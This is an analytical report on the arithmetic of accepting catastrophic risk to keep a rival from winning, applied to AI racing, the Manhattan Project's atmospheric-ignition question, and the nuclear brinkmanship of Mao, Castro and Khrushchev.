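# Accepting Catastrophic Risk to Stop a Rival From Winning

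## The choice between running a risk and letting a rival go first

States and companies have gone ahead with plans that endangered everyone, including themselves, because they feared that a rival would succeed first and thought this would be nearly as bad as the disaster they were risking, or worse. The builders of the first atomic bomb weighed such a danger against the prospect of a German bomb. Cold War leaders and philosophers weighed nuclear war against the victory of the opposing bloc. Governments and AI companies now weigh the hazards of advanced AI against the chance that a competitor will build it first.

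People on the same side of such a contest may accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about what to do, because the decision also depends on what the rival would do after winning and how bad that would be. Simple arithmetic shows when an agreed estimate can change what people do despite this disagreement, which matters in practice to anyone who studies such dangers or warns of them.

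### The risk threshold

"Catastrophe" here means a disaster that all sides risk, such as nuclear war, human extinction or a loss of control over AI, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Catastrophe has the value 0, the actor's own safe success has the value 1, and a rival's safe victory has the value 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". Enmity measures what an actor stands to lose if the rival wins safely, and it need not involve hatred. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced this scale for a model of competing AI projects. An actor with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and an actor with an enmity of 1 thinks the rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets the values in between as proportions, so that at an e of 0.4 a rival's win is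 40% as bad as catastrophe.

Two probabilities complete the picture. The accident risk, r, is the probability that the actor's own project ends in catastrophe, and q is the same probability for the rival's project. Going first yields 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise, so on average it is worth 1 − r. Letting the rival go first yields 1 − e with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise, so on average it is worth (1 − q)(1 − e). Decision theorists call such averages expected utilities. The actor does better by going first as long as

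r < 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the highest accident risk at which the actor would still go ahead. If the rival's project is perfectly safe, q is 0 and the threshold is e.

Suppose two officials, Ruth and Karl, advise the same government. They have read the same technical report and accept its estimates that their own project has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the rival's has none. Going first is therefore worth 0.85 to both. Ruth's enmity is 0.1, so she values yielding at 0.90 and advises yielding. Karl's is 0.3, so he values yielding at 0.70 and advises going ahead.

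Health researchers ask patients much the same question in a method called the standard gamble. In *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, researchers asked patients to imagine spending the rest of their lives in less than perfect health and to name the highest risk of immediate death they would accept from a treatment that would otherwise cure them. A patient who would accept a risk of at most 30% values the imagined condition at 0.7, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Karl's attitude to the rival's victory has the same structure.

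### When new evidence changes a decision

New evidence about the accident risk, r, changes an official's decision only if it moves r across that official's threshold, which is 10% for Ruth and 30% for Karl. If a new study lowers r to 5%, going first is worth 0.95 and both officials recommend it. If the study instead raises r to 40%, going first is worth 0.60 and both recommend yielding. Between 10% and 30%, they disagree. A revision from 11% to 9% reverses Ruth's advice, while a much larger one, from 15% to 28%, changes neither official's advice even though it nearly doubles the estimated risk.

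Doctors have worked with the same idea since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating. One consequence, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, is that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. The threshold depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples: clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

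The rival's accident risk also matters. If q is 20%, yielding is worth 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, to Karl, and his threshold rises from 30% to 44%. Ruth's rises from 10% to 28%. Her own side's accident risk is still 15% and her view of the rival's intentions has not changed, but she now joins Karl in going ahead. Learning that a rival is careless can therefore lead a cautious actor to take the risk itself.

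A warning about the technology in general raises r and q together. When the two are equal, the factor 1 − r appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving only the condition that e is greater than 0. An actor who is sure that the rival will go ahead and run exactly the same risk therefore goes first at any risk short of certainty, even with very slight enmity. Both sides may accept a sound warning and still not change what they do.

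| Enmity (e) | Threshold if q is 0 | Threshold if q is 20% | Threshold if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 120% | 116% | 110% |

In the last two rows, enmity reaches 1 and then exceeds it. At exactly 1, the rival's safe victory is worth 0, the same as catastrophe, and the actor goes ahead at any risk short of certainty. Above 1, the rival's safe victory is worse than catastrophe. It is worth −0.2 when e is 1.2, and the threshold above 100% means that the actor would choose even certain catastrophe over yielding, provided the rival has some chance of succeeding safely. The effect of q also reverses. Yielding is worth −0.2 if the rival's project is sure to be safe but −0.1 if it has an even chance of disaster, so an actor of this kind who cannot go first prefers the rival's attempt to end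 in catastrophe. The actor's decision to go ahead does not depend on the estimate of r, and only a change in e could alter it.

In the multiple sclerosis study, patients could answer that they would take the treatment even with no chance of success, and the researchers then counted the imagined condition as worse than death. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a hostile government's rule could ever be that bad.

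### When both sides reason this way

Ruth and Karl treat the rival's conduct as fixed, but in practice the rival is making the same calculation about them. Game theorists describe the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe two actors considering a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) When both are holding back, either actor can go from 3 to 4 by racing. When both are racing, an actor that stops alone drops from 2 to 0. Mutual racing is therefore the equilibrium, even though both actors would be better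 off if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and actors can end up in it without being foolish or malicious.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this table to dispute it. They argue that advocates of racing understate its dangers, and that each side can influence whether the other races, through cooperation and perhaps through deterrence. In effect, they add a third option to the two that Ruth and Karl considered. Suppose an enforceable agreement under which nobody goes first would be worth 0.9 to Karl. He would prefer it to going ahead (0.85) and to yielding (0.70), so although he advises never yielding at a 15% risk, he would readily advise his government to sign. The threshold applies to the choice between going ahead and yielding, so a third option can change what people do even if r, q and e stay the same.

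Another objection is that some competitors do not want restraint at all. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2025, Karnofsky denied that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. He said that too many of the people involved do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care about them, and would welcome a competitor's withdrawal because it improved their own chances. A prisoner's dilemma requires every player to prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, and such people do not. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, one of the competitors, and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, so this reading suits his own position. Still, his claim about what other developers want is a factual one, and it matters a good deal to whether an agreement would attract them.

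### Technical, political and evaluative disagreement

In *Facts and Values*, C. L. Stevenson (1963) distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when they hold opinions that cannot both be true, like doctors who differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when they have preferences that cannot both be satisfied, like two friends who want to dine at different restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example close to the subject of this report from his earlier book *Ethics and Language* (1944). A mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous. The son agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

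Most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union and a company arguing over wages may differ about the cost of living and the firm's earnings, but they argue mainly because one side wants higher pay and the other does not. Stevenson concluded that a fact is relevant to the argument only if it is likely to change somebody's attitude. The company gains nothing by truthfully pointing out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. He also concluded that the argument ends when the attitudes agree, even if some differences of belief remain. Both points apply to the risk threshold. Revising r from 15% to 28% is irrelevant to Ruth and Karl because it is unlikely to change either's attitude. And if two officials share Karl's enmity but one puts the accident risk at 5% and the other at 25%, they have no practical reason to settle their difference,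 since both would go ahead.

Stevenson held that attitudes often depend on beliefs, so people who come to agree about the facts may also come to agree in attitude. He saw no guarantee of this, since two people could in principle share every belief, reason without error and still want different things. He declined to say how often this happens.

For choices about rivals, it is more useful to divide disagreements into three kinds than into Stevenson's two. Technical disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is, and so about the values of r and q. Political disagreement is about what the rival would do after winning and how long its rule would last. Evaluative disagreement is between people who expect the same things to happen but differ on how bad they would be. Technical and political disagreements are both disagreements in belief, but the political ones affect the calculation through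 e, which also depends on people's values.

Ruth and Karl could have reached their different values of e by either route. Suppose they both consider permanent tyranny as bad as catastrophe, and any other result of the rival's victory harmless. If Ruth puts the chance of permanent tyranny at 10% and Karl puts it at 30%, they arrive at 0.1 and 0.3. Their disagreement is political, and it can be informed by evidence about how the rival governs the territory it already holds, how strong its internal opposition is, and how long comparable regimes have lasted. The chance of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse, may matter a great deal, because a tyranny that collapses after thirty years is a far smaller loss than one that never does. Suppose instead that both put the chance of permanent tyranny at 30%, but Ruth thinks it only a third as bad as catastrophe while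 Karl still thinks it equally bad. They again arrive at 0.1 and 0.3, but their disagreement is now evaluative.

The two versions of the story have different outcomes if both officials learn that the rival would certainly impose a permanent tyranny. In the political version, both then have an enmity of 1 and no longer disagree. In the evaluative version, Karl's enmity rises to 1 but Ruth's rises only to about 0.33, so the shared evidence widens their disagreement.

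Some disagreements that seem to be about values are partly about facts. Stevenson pointed out that people can disagree in belief about attitudes, as when two observers differ over whether most voters will favour a tax. Whether people living under the rival would come to accept its rule is also a factual question about attitudes. The case for racing to AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, also rests heavily on forecasts that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate the world, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is, and that some other actor is racing or will race. None of these is an estimate of accident risk. Someone who comes to doubt that AGI would allow domination has reason to lower e without changing their values, because the losers could then eventually catch up.

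### Enmity and the taste for risk

An actor may also run the risk because it likes gambles. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin-flip between $100 and nothing. Alice prefers it because of how she values the outcomes, since she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but his attitude to risk makes him unwilling to chance ending up with nothing. Standard expected-utility theory doesn't represent Bob's reason separately and treats both of them as people who value the second $50 less than the first.

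Enmity is a reason of Alice's kind, because it concerns how bad one outcome is. A taste for risk is of Bob's kind, although it works in the opposite direction. Buchak's remedy is to let people give the chance of a better outcome more or less weight than its probability. Suppose an official has Ruth's low enmity of 0.1 but is bold, and treats an 85% chance of safe success as if it were 92%. Going first then scores 0.92 against 0.90 for yielding, so the official goes ahead, as Karl does. An observer who saw only the decision could not tell them apart. Offering both the same odds in a matter that involves no rival could distinguish them, because only the bold official would still be drawn to the gamble.

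A third motive is the size of the prize. Karnofsky imagined developers who would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. If the remaining 80% preserves the status quo, the bet raises expected utility for anyone who values the status quo less than half as much as that success. Such a developer need not mind if someone else wins, so reassurance about a rival's intentions would not deter them.

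### What the numbers leave out

People often choose in ways that no set of utilities can reproduce. Buchak discusses an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If nothing has the value 0, the first preference implies that 0.1 times the value of $5 million exceeds 0.11 times the value of $1 million, and the second implies the reverse. Certainty seems to attract people in a way that the averages do not capture. Yielding to a perfectly safe rival also brings a certain outcome, so an official's threshold in that case may be a poor guide to what the official would do if the rival's project carried some risk.

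Small choices are also a poor guide to large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, at every level of wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one no matter how much they could win. Even in medicine, where similar decisions recur constantly, researchers have not agreed on how to measure the therapeutic threshold, despite repeated attempts. A head of government may face a choice about a shared catastrophe only once, and may never have settled on a number for e.

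Leaders also have reasons to misstate any numbers they have. A leader who wants a rival to back down gains by appearing to dread the rival's victory, because seeming willing to accept a high risk to prevent it makes a threat to go ahead believable. A leader who needs money or permission for a project gains by making the accident risk sound small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies, including OpenAI, have opposed particular regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would harm American prospects in a race with China. The companies may believe this, but they would have a commercial reason to say it even if they didn't, so it is weak evidence of how bad they think a Chinese victory would be.

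Conduct can also be explained in more than one way. Stevenson imagined an onlooker who sees a chess expert open weakly against a novice and cannot tell whether the expert misjudges the move or is being kind. Similarly, a government that goes ahead despite a published risk of 15% may feel high enmity toward its rival, or it may privately believe that the risk is 5%. Letters, minutes of closed meetings and decisions that required the speaker to give something up help to distinguish these explanations, and they deserve more weight than speeches.

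## Atmospheric ignition and the fear of a German atomic bomb, 1942 to 1946

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British help, faced an early version of this choice. In the summer of 1942, a few of them asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists also feared that Germany was building a bomb. They settled the ignition question by calculation within a few years. When the German threat disappeared, almost nobody acted differently.

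### Teller's question

That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led a small group of physicists studying possible bombs at Berkeley. One of them, Hans Bethe, recalled in an interview that Edward Teller came into the office and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air (quoted in Bess, *Planet in Peril*, 2022). Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

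Oppenheimer took the matter to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Bethe, meanwhile, calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would overcome their electrical repulsion and react, and found a chain reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in more detail at Los Alamos. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the further calculations convinced Teller too. The danger had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were very cautious.

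Bethe said that by the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. His only worry was that its initiator, which he had helped design, would fail. The evening before, Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would burn only New Mexico or the whole planet. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's overseers, had expected, and for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

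### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report of August 1946. It was written a year after Trinity, so the wartime calculations may have differed in detail. LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. A reaction can sustain itself only if the gain at least equals the loss.

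To estimate the energy gain, they considered mainly the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every collision within the nuclei's geometric size produced a reaction. They also credited each reaction with the full 17.7 MeV. A second estimate allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart.

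The hot region loses energy through its electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which radiate it as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. Wiescher and Langanke explain that "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". If the factor is above 1, the region cools and the reaction dies out. The factor fell as the temperature rose, but even on the pessimistic assumption its minimum was about 1.6, reached at a little over 10 MeV. That is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas an atomic explosion heats the air to a few million.

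A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air at once, or the fast particles from the first reactions would escape the hot region before they could keep it hot. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" put the smallest dangerous volume at a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, over a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. In a larger fireball, electrons would lose still more energy through collisions with light, known as the Compton effect.

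LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the air, but allowed that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Wiescher and Langanke report that physicists at Oak Ridge began to supply the data in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose. Their measurements confirmed the argument by showing that nitrogen nuclei were less likely to fuse than LA-602 had assumed. This confirmation came years after the Trinity test, whose safety had depended on the argument.

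### Compton's three in a million

Compton described his talk with Oppenheimer in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). In the passage that Ord quotes, he called igniting the air or the sea "the ultimate catastrophe". He gave no figure for the risk there, but he thought living as a slave under Nazi rule would be better than taking any chance of bringing down the "final curtain" on the human race.

The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly* in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in one million. It came out slightly lower. An addendum to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three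 million, which is nine times smaller and probably a slip, since it conflicts with her own words.

There are good reasons to doubt that Compton ever set such a limit. Buck wrote seventeen years after the conversation in Michigan, and the later accounts take the number from her article. Nautilus reports Bethe's disbelief in 1982 and writes only that the calculations "allegedly" satisfied the limit. The physics gives another reason for doubt, because a calculation like the one in LA-602 yields a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and a safety factor of 1.6 does not translate into any particular chance of disaster. A probability would have to express how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake, and no surviving account explains how anyone estimated that at three in a million.

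The number also looks strange as a risk threshold. When the rival's project carries no accident risk, the threshold equals e, so Compton's enmity toward Nazi Germany would have been 0.000003, meaning he would have considered a victory for Hitler about three millionths as bad as the end of mankind. The memoir's phrasing is more extreme, because a person who would accept Nazi rule rather than run any chance of ending mankind has an enmity of 0 and does not mind who wins. That is hard to believe of anyone at war with Hitler, let alone a man helping to build a bomb to use against him.

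Someone could defend the limit of three in a million by counting all the generations that extinction would prevent. Suppose a thousand years of Nazi rule were a total loss and everything afterwards were unharmed. The limit would then be right if mankind otherwise had about 330 million years ahead of it. Compton's phrase "final curtain" shows that he was thinking of mankind's whole future, but nothing in the quoted passages suggests that he made such a calculation.

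The limit makes more sense if it applied only to the Trinity test. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so cancelling the test would have meant finishing the war against Japan without the bomb, rather than Nazi rule. A person could reasonably refuse to accept even a very small chance of ending the world to avoid that. But Buck's article and the memoir both compare the danger with slavery under the Nazis, which was the choice in 1942.

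### If Germany had tested first

Compton's comparison also assumed that accepting Nazi rule would keep the atmosphere safe. Ord points out that if an atomic bomb could ignite the air, a secret German project could have caused the same disaster.

Let r be the chance that an atomic explosion ignites the atmosphere, and g the chance that Germany would explode a bomb if the United States held back. The accident risk after yielding, q, is then g × r. If yielding means Nazi rule, as Compton supposed, the threshold formula becomes

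r < e / (1 − g(1 − e)).

If there is no chance of a German bomb, the right-hand side is e. If a German bomb is certain, the right-hand side is 1, and the United States does better by going ahead at any risk short of certainty. An official with an enmity of 0.1 who gives Germany an even chance of exploding a bomb has a threshold of about 18%. This reasoning makes Compton's reported limit even harder to take literally, because if he also gave Germany an even chance, a limit of three in a million implies an enmity of only about 1.5 in a million.

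German physicists had a related worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, although he also joked about it. It is unclear from Speer's account how much this danger influenced Hitler's view of the research. Hitler already thought it offered little profit, and his conversation with Speer confirmed that view.

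If the American calculation had shown that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, abandoning the bomb in secret would have protected the world only if Germany also failed to build one. Warning the Germans might have done more, since neither government could gain from burning the atmosphere. The Germans would have had good reason to suspect a trick, but they could have checked the physics themselves.

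### Why calculation was enough

Ruth and Karl, the officials with thresholds of 10% and 30%, would both have gone ahead once the physicists put the danger far below one in a thousand, and so would someone much more cautious than Ruth. Nobody had to settle how bad a Nazi victory would be. The physicists could also check the estimate against laws of nature they all accepted, and the result did not depend on anybody's intentions.

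Ord doubts that the wartime physicists checked well enough whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. His main evidence is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers of that hydrogen bomb assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in its fuel, would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. They had spent longer on this calculation than the wartime physicists had spent on ignition, so Ord isn't satisfied that the chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation was below 1%.

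LA-602 exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty, while the Castle Bravo designers left out a reaction that made the explosion larger, which weakens the comparison between the two calculations. Ord's doubt still matters a great deal to anyone who would accept only a very small risk. Suppose the ignition argument had a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and that such an error would have left a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The accident risk would then be ten in a million. Ruth and Karl would not hesitate, but Compton should have stopped if he really had set the limit that Buck reported.

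Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar objection before the underwater nuclear tests of 1946, but the tests went ahead. He admitted that nuclear physics was not his field, but said that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a great disaster seemed very weak. He worried most that the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the assurances had been.

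### When the German threat disappeared

Fear of a German bomb had done much to start British and American work on atomic weapons. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had left Germany, wrote the memorandum that launched the British programme. They argued that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. They therefore wanted production to begin quickly, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later said he had kept on with the idea because some German scientists had very probably had it too. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

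The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Ord writes that Germany had a military nuclear project by 1939 and that in April 1942 its physicists demonstrated a reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission under the physicist Samuel Goudsmit captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. A 1958 review in The Spectator dates Goudsmit's discovery to 1945, when the mission was still gathering evidence.

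Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. He later said he had joined only because he thought the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned that the Germans had given up their project, he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished.

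Most of his colleagues may not have seen the intelligence, but all of them knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and they still tested the bomb in July. The surrender removed the rival's victory from the comparison in the threshold formula, so anyone who had been working solely to prevent a Nazi bomb no longer had a reason to continue.

Some had other reasons. The war with Japan was still going on, and many hoped that the bomb would end it. Compton's memoir, quoted in CERN Courier, suggests a broader motive. Compton asked Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but he challenged Compton to name an agency that could serve it better than the United States. Someone who believed that the United States served mankind best would have a reason to want it to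 get the bomb first whoever the rival was, even after Germany's defeat.

The work itself was also attractive. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) gathers several participants' recollections. One compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing. Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb. These are memories from after the war, and Oppenheimer's remark is about the whole project, so they can't show how much each motive mattered in 1945.

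Some of those who stayed tried to change how governments would use or control the weapon. In 1945 Leo Szilard, who had persuaded Einstein to sign the letter to Roosevelt, petitioned the government to give Japan a chance to surrender, knowing the terms, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner, hoping to prevent such a race. Both efforts failed. Szilard and Bohr feared a war between nuclear powers even before anyone had calculated that its smoke might cool the whole planet. Physicists could not rule out such a war by comparing rates of energy gain and loss, as they had done for atmospheric ignition.

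## Mao, Castro and Khrushchev on surviving a nuclear war, 1957 to 1963

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the war that Szilard and Bohr had feared was possible. Mao Zedong, Nikita Khrushchev and later Fidel Castro led communist governments that saw the United States as an enemy and expected capitalism to disappear eventually. All three agreed that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people, but they disagreed about how much risk of one was worth running, which helped break up the alliance between Moscow and Beijing.

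### Mao's speech in Moscow

On 18 November 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union had launched the first two satellites, Mao addressed a conference of communist parties in Moscow. A translation from a Russian archive, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), records his estimate that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or 900 million, though he thought this figure too low if the bombs really fell. He called the prospect "very scary", but said it would not be that bad even if half of mankind died. He had told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who was more pessimistic, that the other half would remain, imperialism would be completely destroyed and the whole world would be socialist. The population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

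Mao was describing a worst case in which the imperialists forced a war on the socialist countries, not proposing a war. Just before this passage, he asked for fifteen years of peace, in which he expected the Soviet Union to overtake America and China to overtake Britain. He also admitted that China had no atomic bomb, only grenades, and said that it relied on the bombs of its "elder brother", the Soviet Union.

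Enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from catastrophe, so it rises when catastrophe seems less terrible, even if the actor's opinion of the rival stays the same. Suppose two communist leaders both count an American victory as a loss of 30. One counts nuclear war as a loss of 100, which gives an enmity of 0.3. The other counts it as a loss of only 40, because the survivors will rebuild under socialism, so his enmity is 0.75. If yielding carries no risk of war, the first leader will accept up to a 30% chance of war to prevent an American victory, and the second will accept up to 75%.

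Two such leaders would differ partly over facts, including the political question of whether the survivors would be socialist and the largely technical question of whether the population would recover within a century. Mao gave the delegates no reason why a nuclear war would destroy the capitalist governments and spare the socialist ones.

### The bomb that Moscow did not send

On 15 October 1957, a month before the speech, the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a prototype atomic bomb, missiles and related technology, according to the Wilson Center. The Soviet Central Committee withdrew the offer of the bomb on 20 June 1959. In its letter, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the committee cited the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, saying Western governments might use Soviet help to China as grounds for abandoning an agreement. It also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would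 protect every country in the socialist camp.

The historians Shen and Xia trace the Soviet reversal on nuclear aid to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China unnerved Soviet leaders by shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home by August 1960, as Shen writes in *Between Aid and Restriction*, but they had already helped China build a nuclear industry. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* ranks the Soviet refusal of nuclear aid among the most important causes of the Sino-Soviet split.

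Mao's speech may have added to Soviet unease, but Moscow did not withdraw its promise of the bomb for another nineteen months. The shelling probably alarmed Moscow more, because it was an act that could start a war. The Soviet Union was committed to defending China, so a war over Taiwan could easily draw it in, and its own safety depended partly on how much risk Beijing would take. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to withhold the bomb even if they only suspected that Mao meant what he had said.

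### Castro's condition

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. In the early hours of 27 October Castro visited the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and stayed until seven in the morning, dictating a letter to Khrushchev that is dated 26 October.

Castro (1962), in *Fidel Castro's Letter*, predicted an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air strike on particular targets, with a full invasion less likely but possible. If the Americans invaded in order to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever, as an act of self-defence. He was asking for a Soviet nuclear strike only in response to a conventional invasion, not after an air strike or before any attack.

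Castro chose his words so carefully that the Soviet ambassador, Alekseev, had trouble following him. In *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, Alekseev (1962) recalled asking Castro outright whether he wanted a first strike. Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should "erase them from the face of the earth" before they could use nuclear weapons. He put the chance of no attack at 5%.

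In his reply of 30 October, Khrushchev told Castro that he had proposed a first strike, without mentioning the condition Castro had attached, and that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). Khrushchev called the proposal wrong, though he said he understood Castro's reasons for it. He wrote that the United States would have suffered enormous losses, but so would the socialist countries, and the Cuban people would have perished. He added that communists did not struggle against imperialism in order to die.

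Castro complained to Alekseev the next day that Khrushchev had misunderstood him or that the translation was at fault. *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) records Alekseev's reply that the translation was correct and Moscow had probably understood the condition, but that even after an invasion it would hardly be right to use nuclear weapons without looking for other means. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, Alekseev said instead that he and the other Soviet official who translated the letter had not known Spanish perfectly. The copy in the Russian foreign ministry's archive, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), does not support this. Its wording is if anything milder, since Castro proposes only "considering" the elimination of the danger once an invasion has begun.

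In his written reply to Khrushchev of 31 October, quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, Castro said the Cubans had known that a nuclear war would annihilate them and had still not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or to yield. The two men thus agreed about what a war would do to Cuba, but only Khrushchev concluded from this that it was right to give way.

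The proposed strike is weaker evidence of Castro's enmity than it first appears. He said at the Havana conference that the Cubans had assumed an invasion would lead to nuclear war in any case. On that assumption, a Soviet first strike would not have made war more likely and would only have decided who struck first. Castro thought striking first would give a considerable advantage, and a leader with much less enmity could have reasoned the same way. His refusal to ask for the missiles' removal is stronger evidence of enmity, because removing them could have lowered the risk. Once talks began, however, he agreed to stop his anti-aircraft batteries from firing on American planes while the talks lasted.

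### Why Khrushchev gave way

Khrushchev had himself accepted a risk of nuclear war when he sent the missiles. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1963), written three months after the crisis, he explained that he had wanted the Americans to choose between giving up their planned invasion of Cuba and facing thermonuclear war. He had understood that the Soviet Union could be drawn in. By late October 1962 the danger looked much greater, and President Kennedy was offering a pledge not to invade Cuba if the missiles were removed. Either change could have led Khrushchev to withdraw them, and because both came at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

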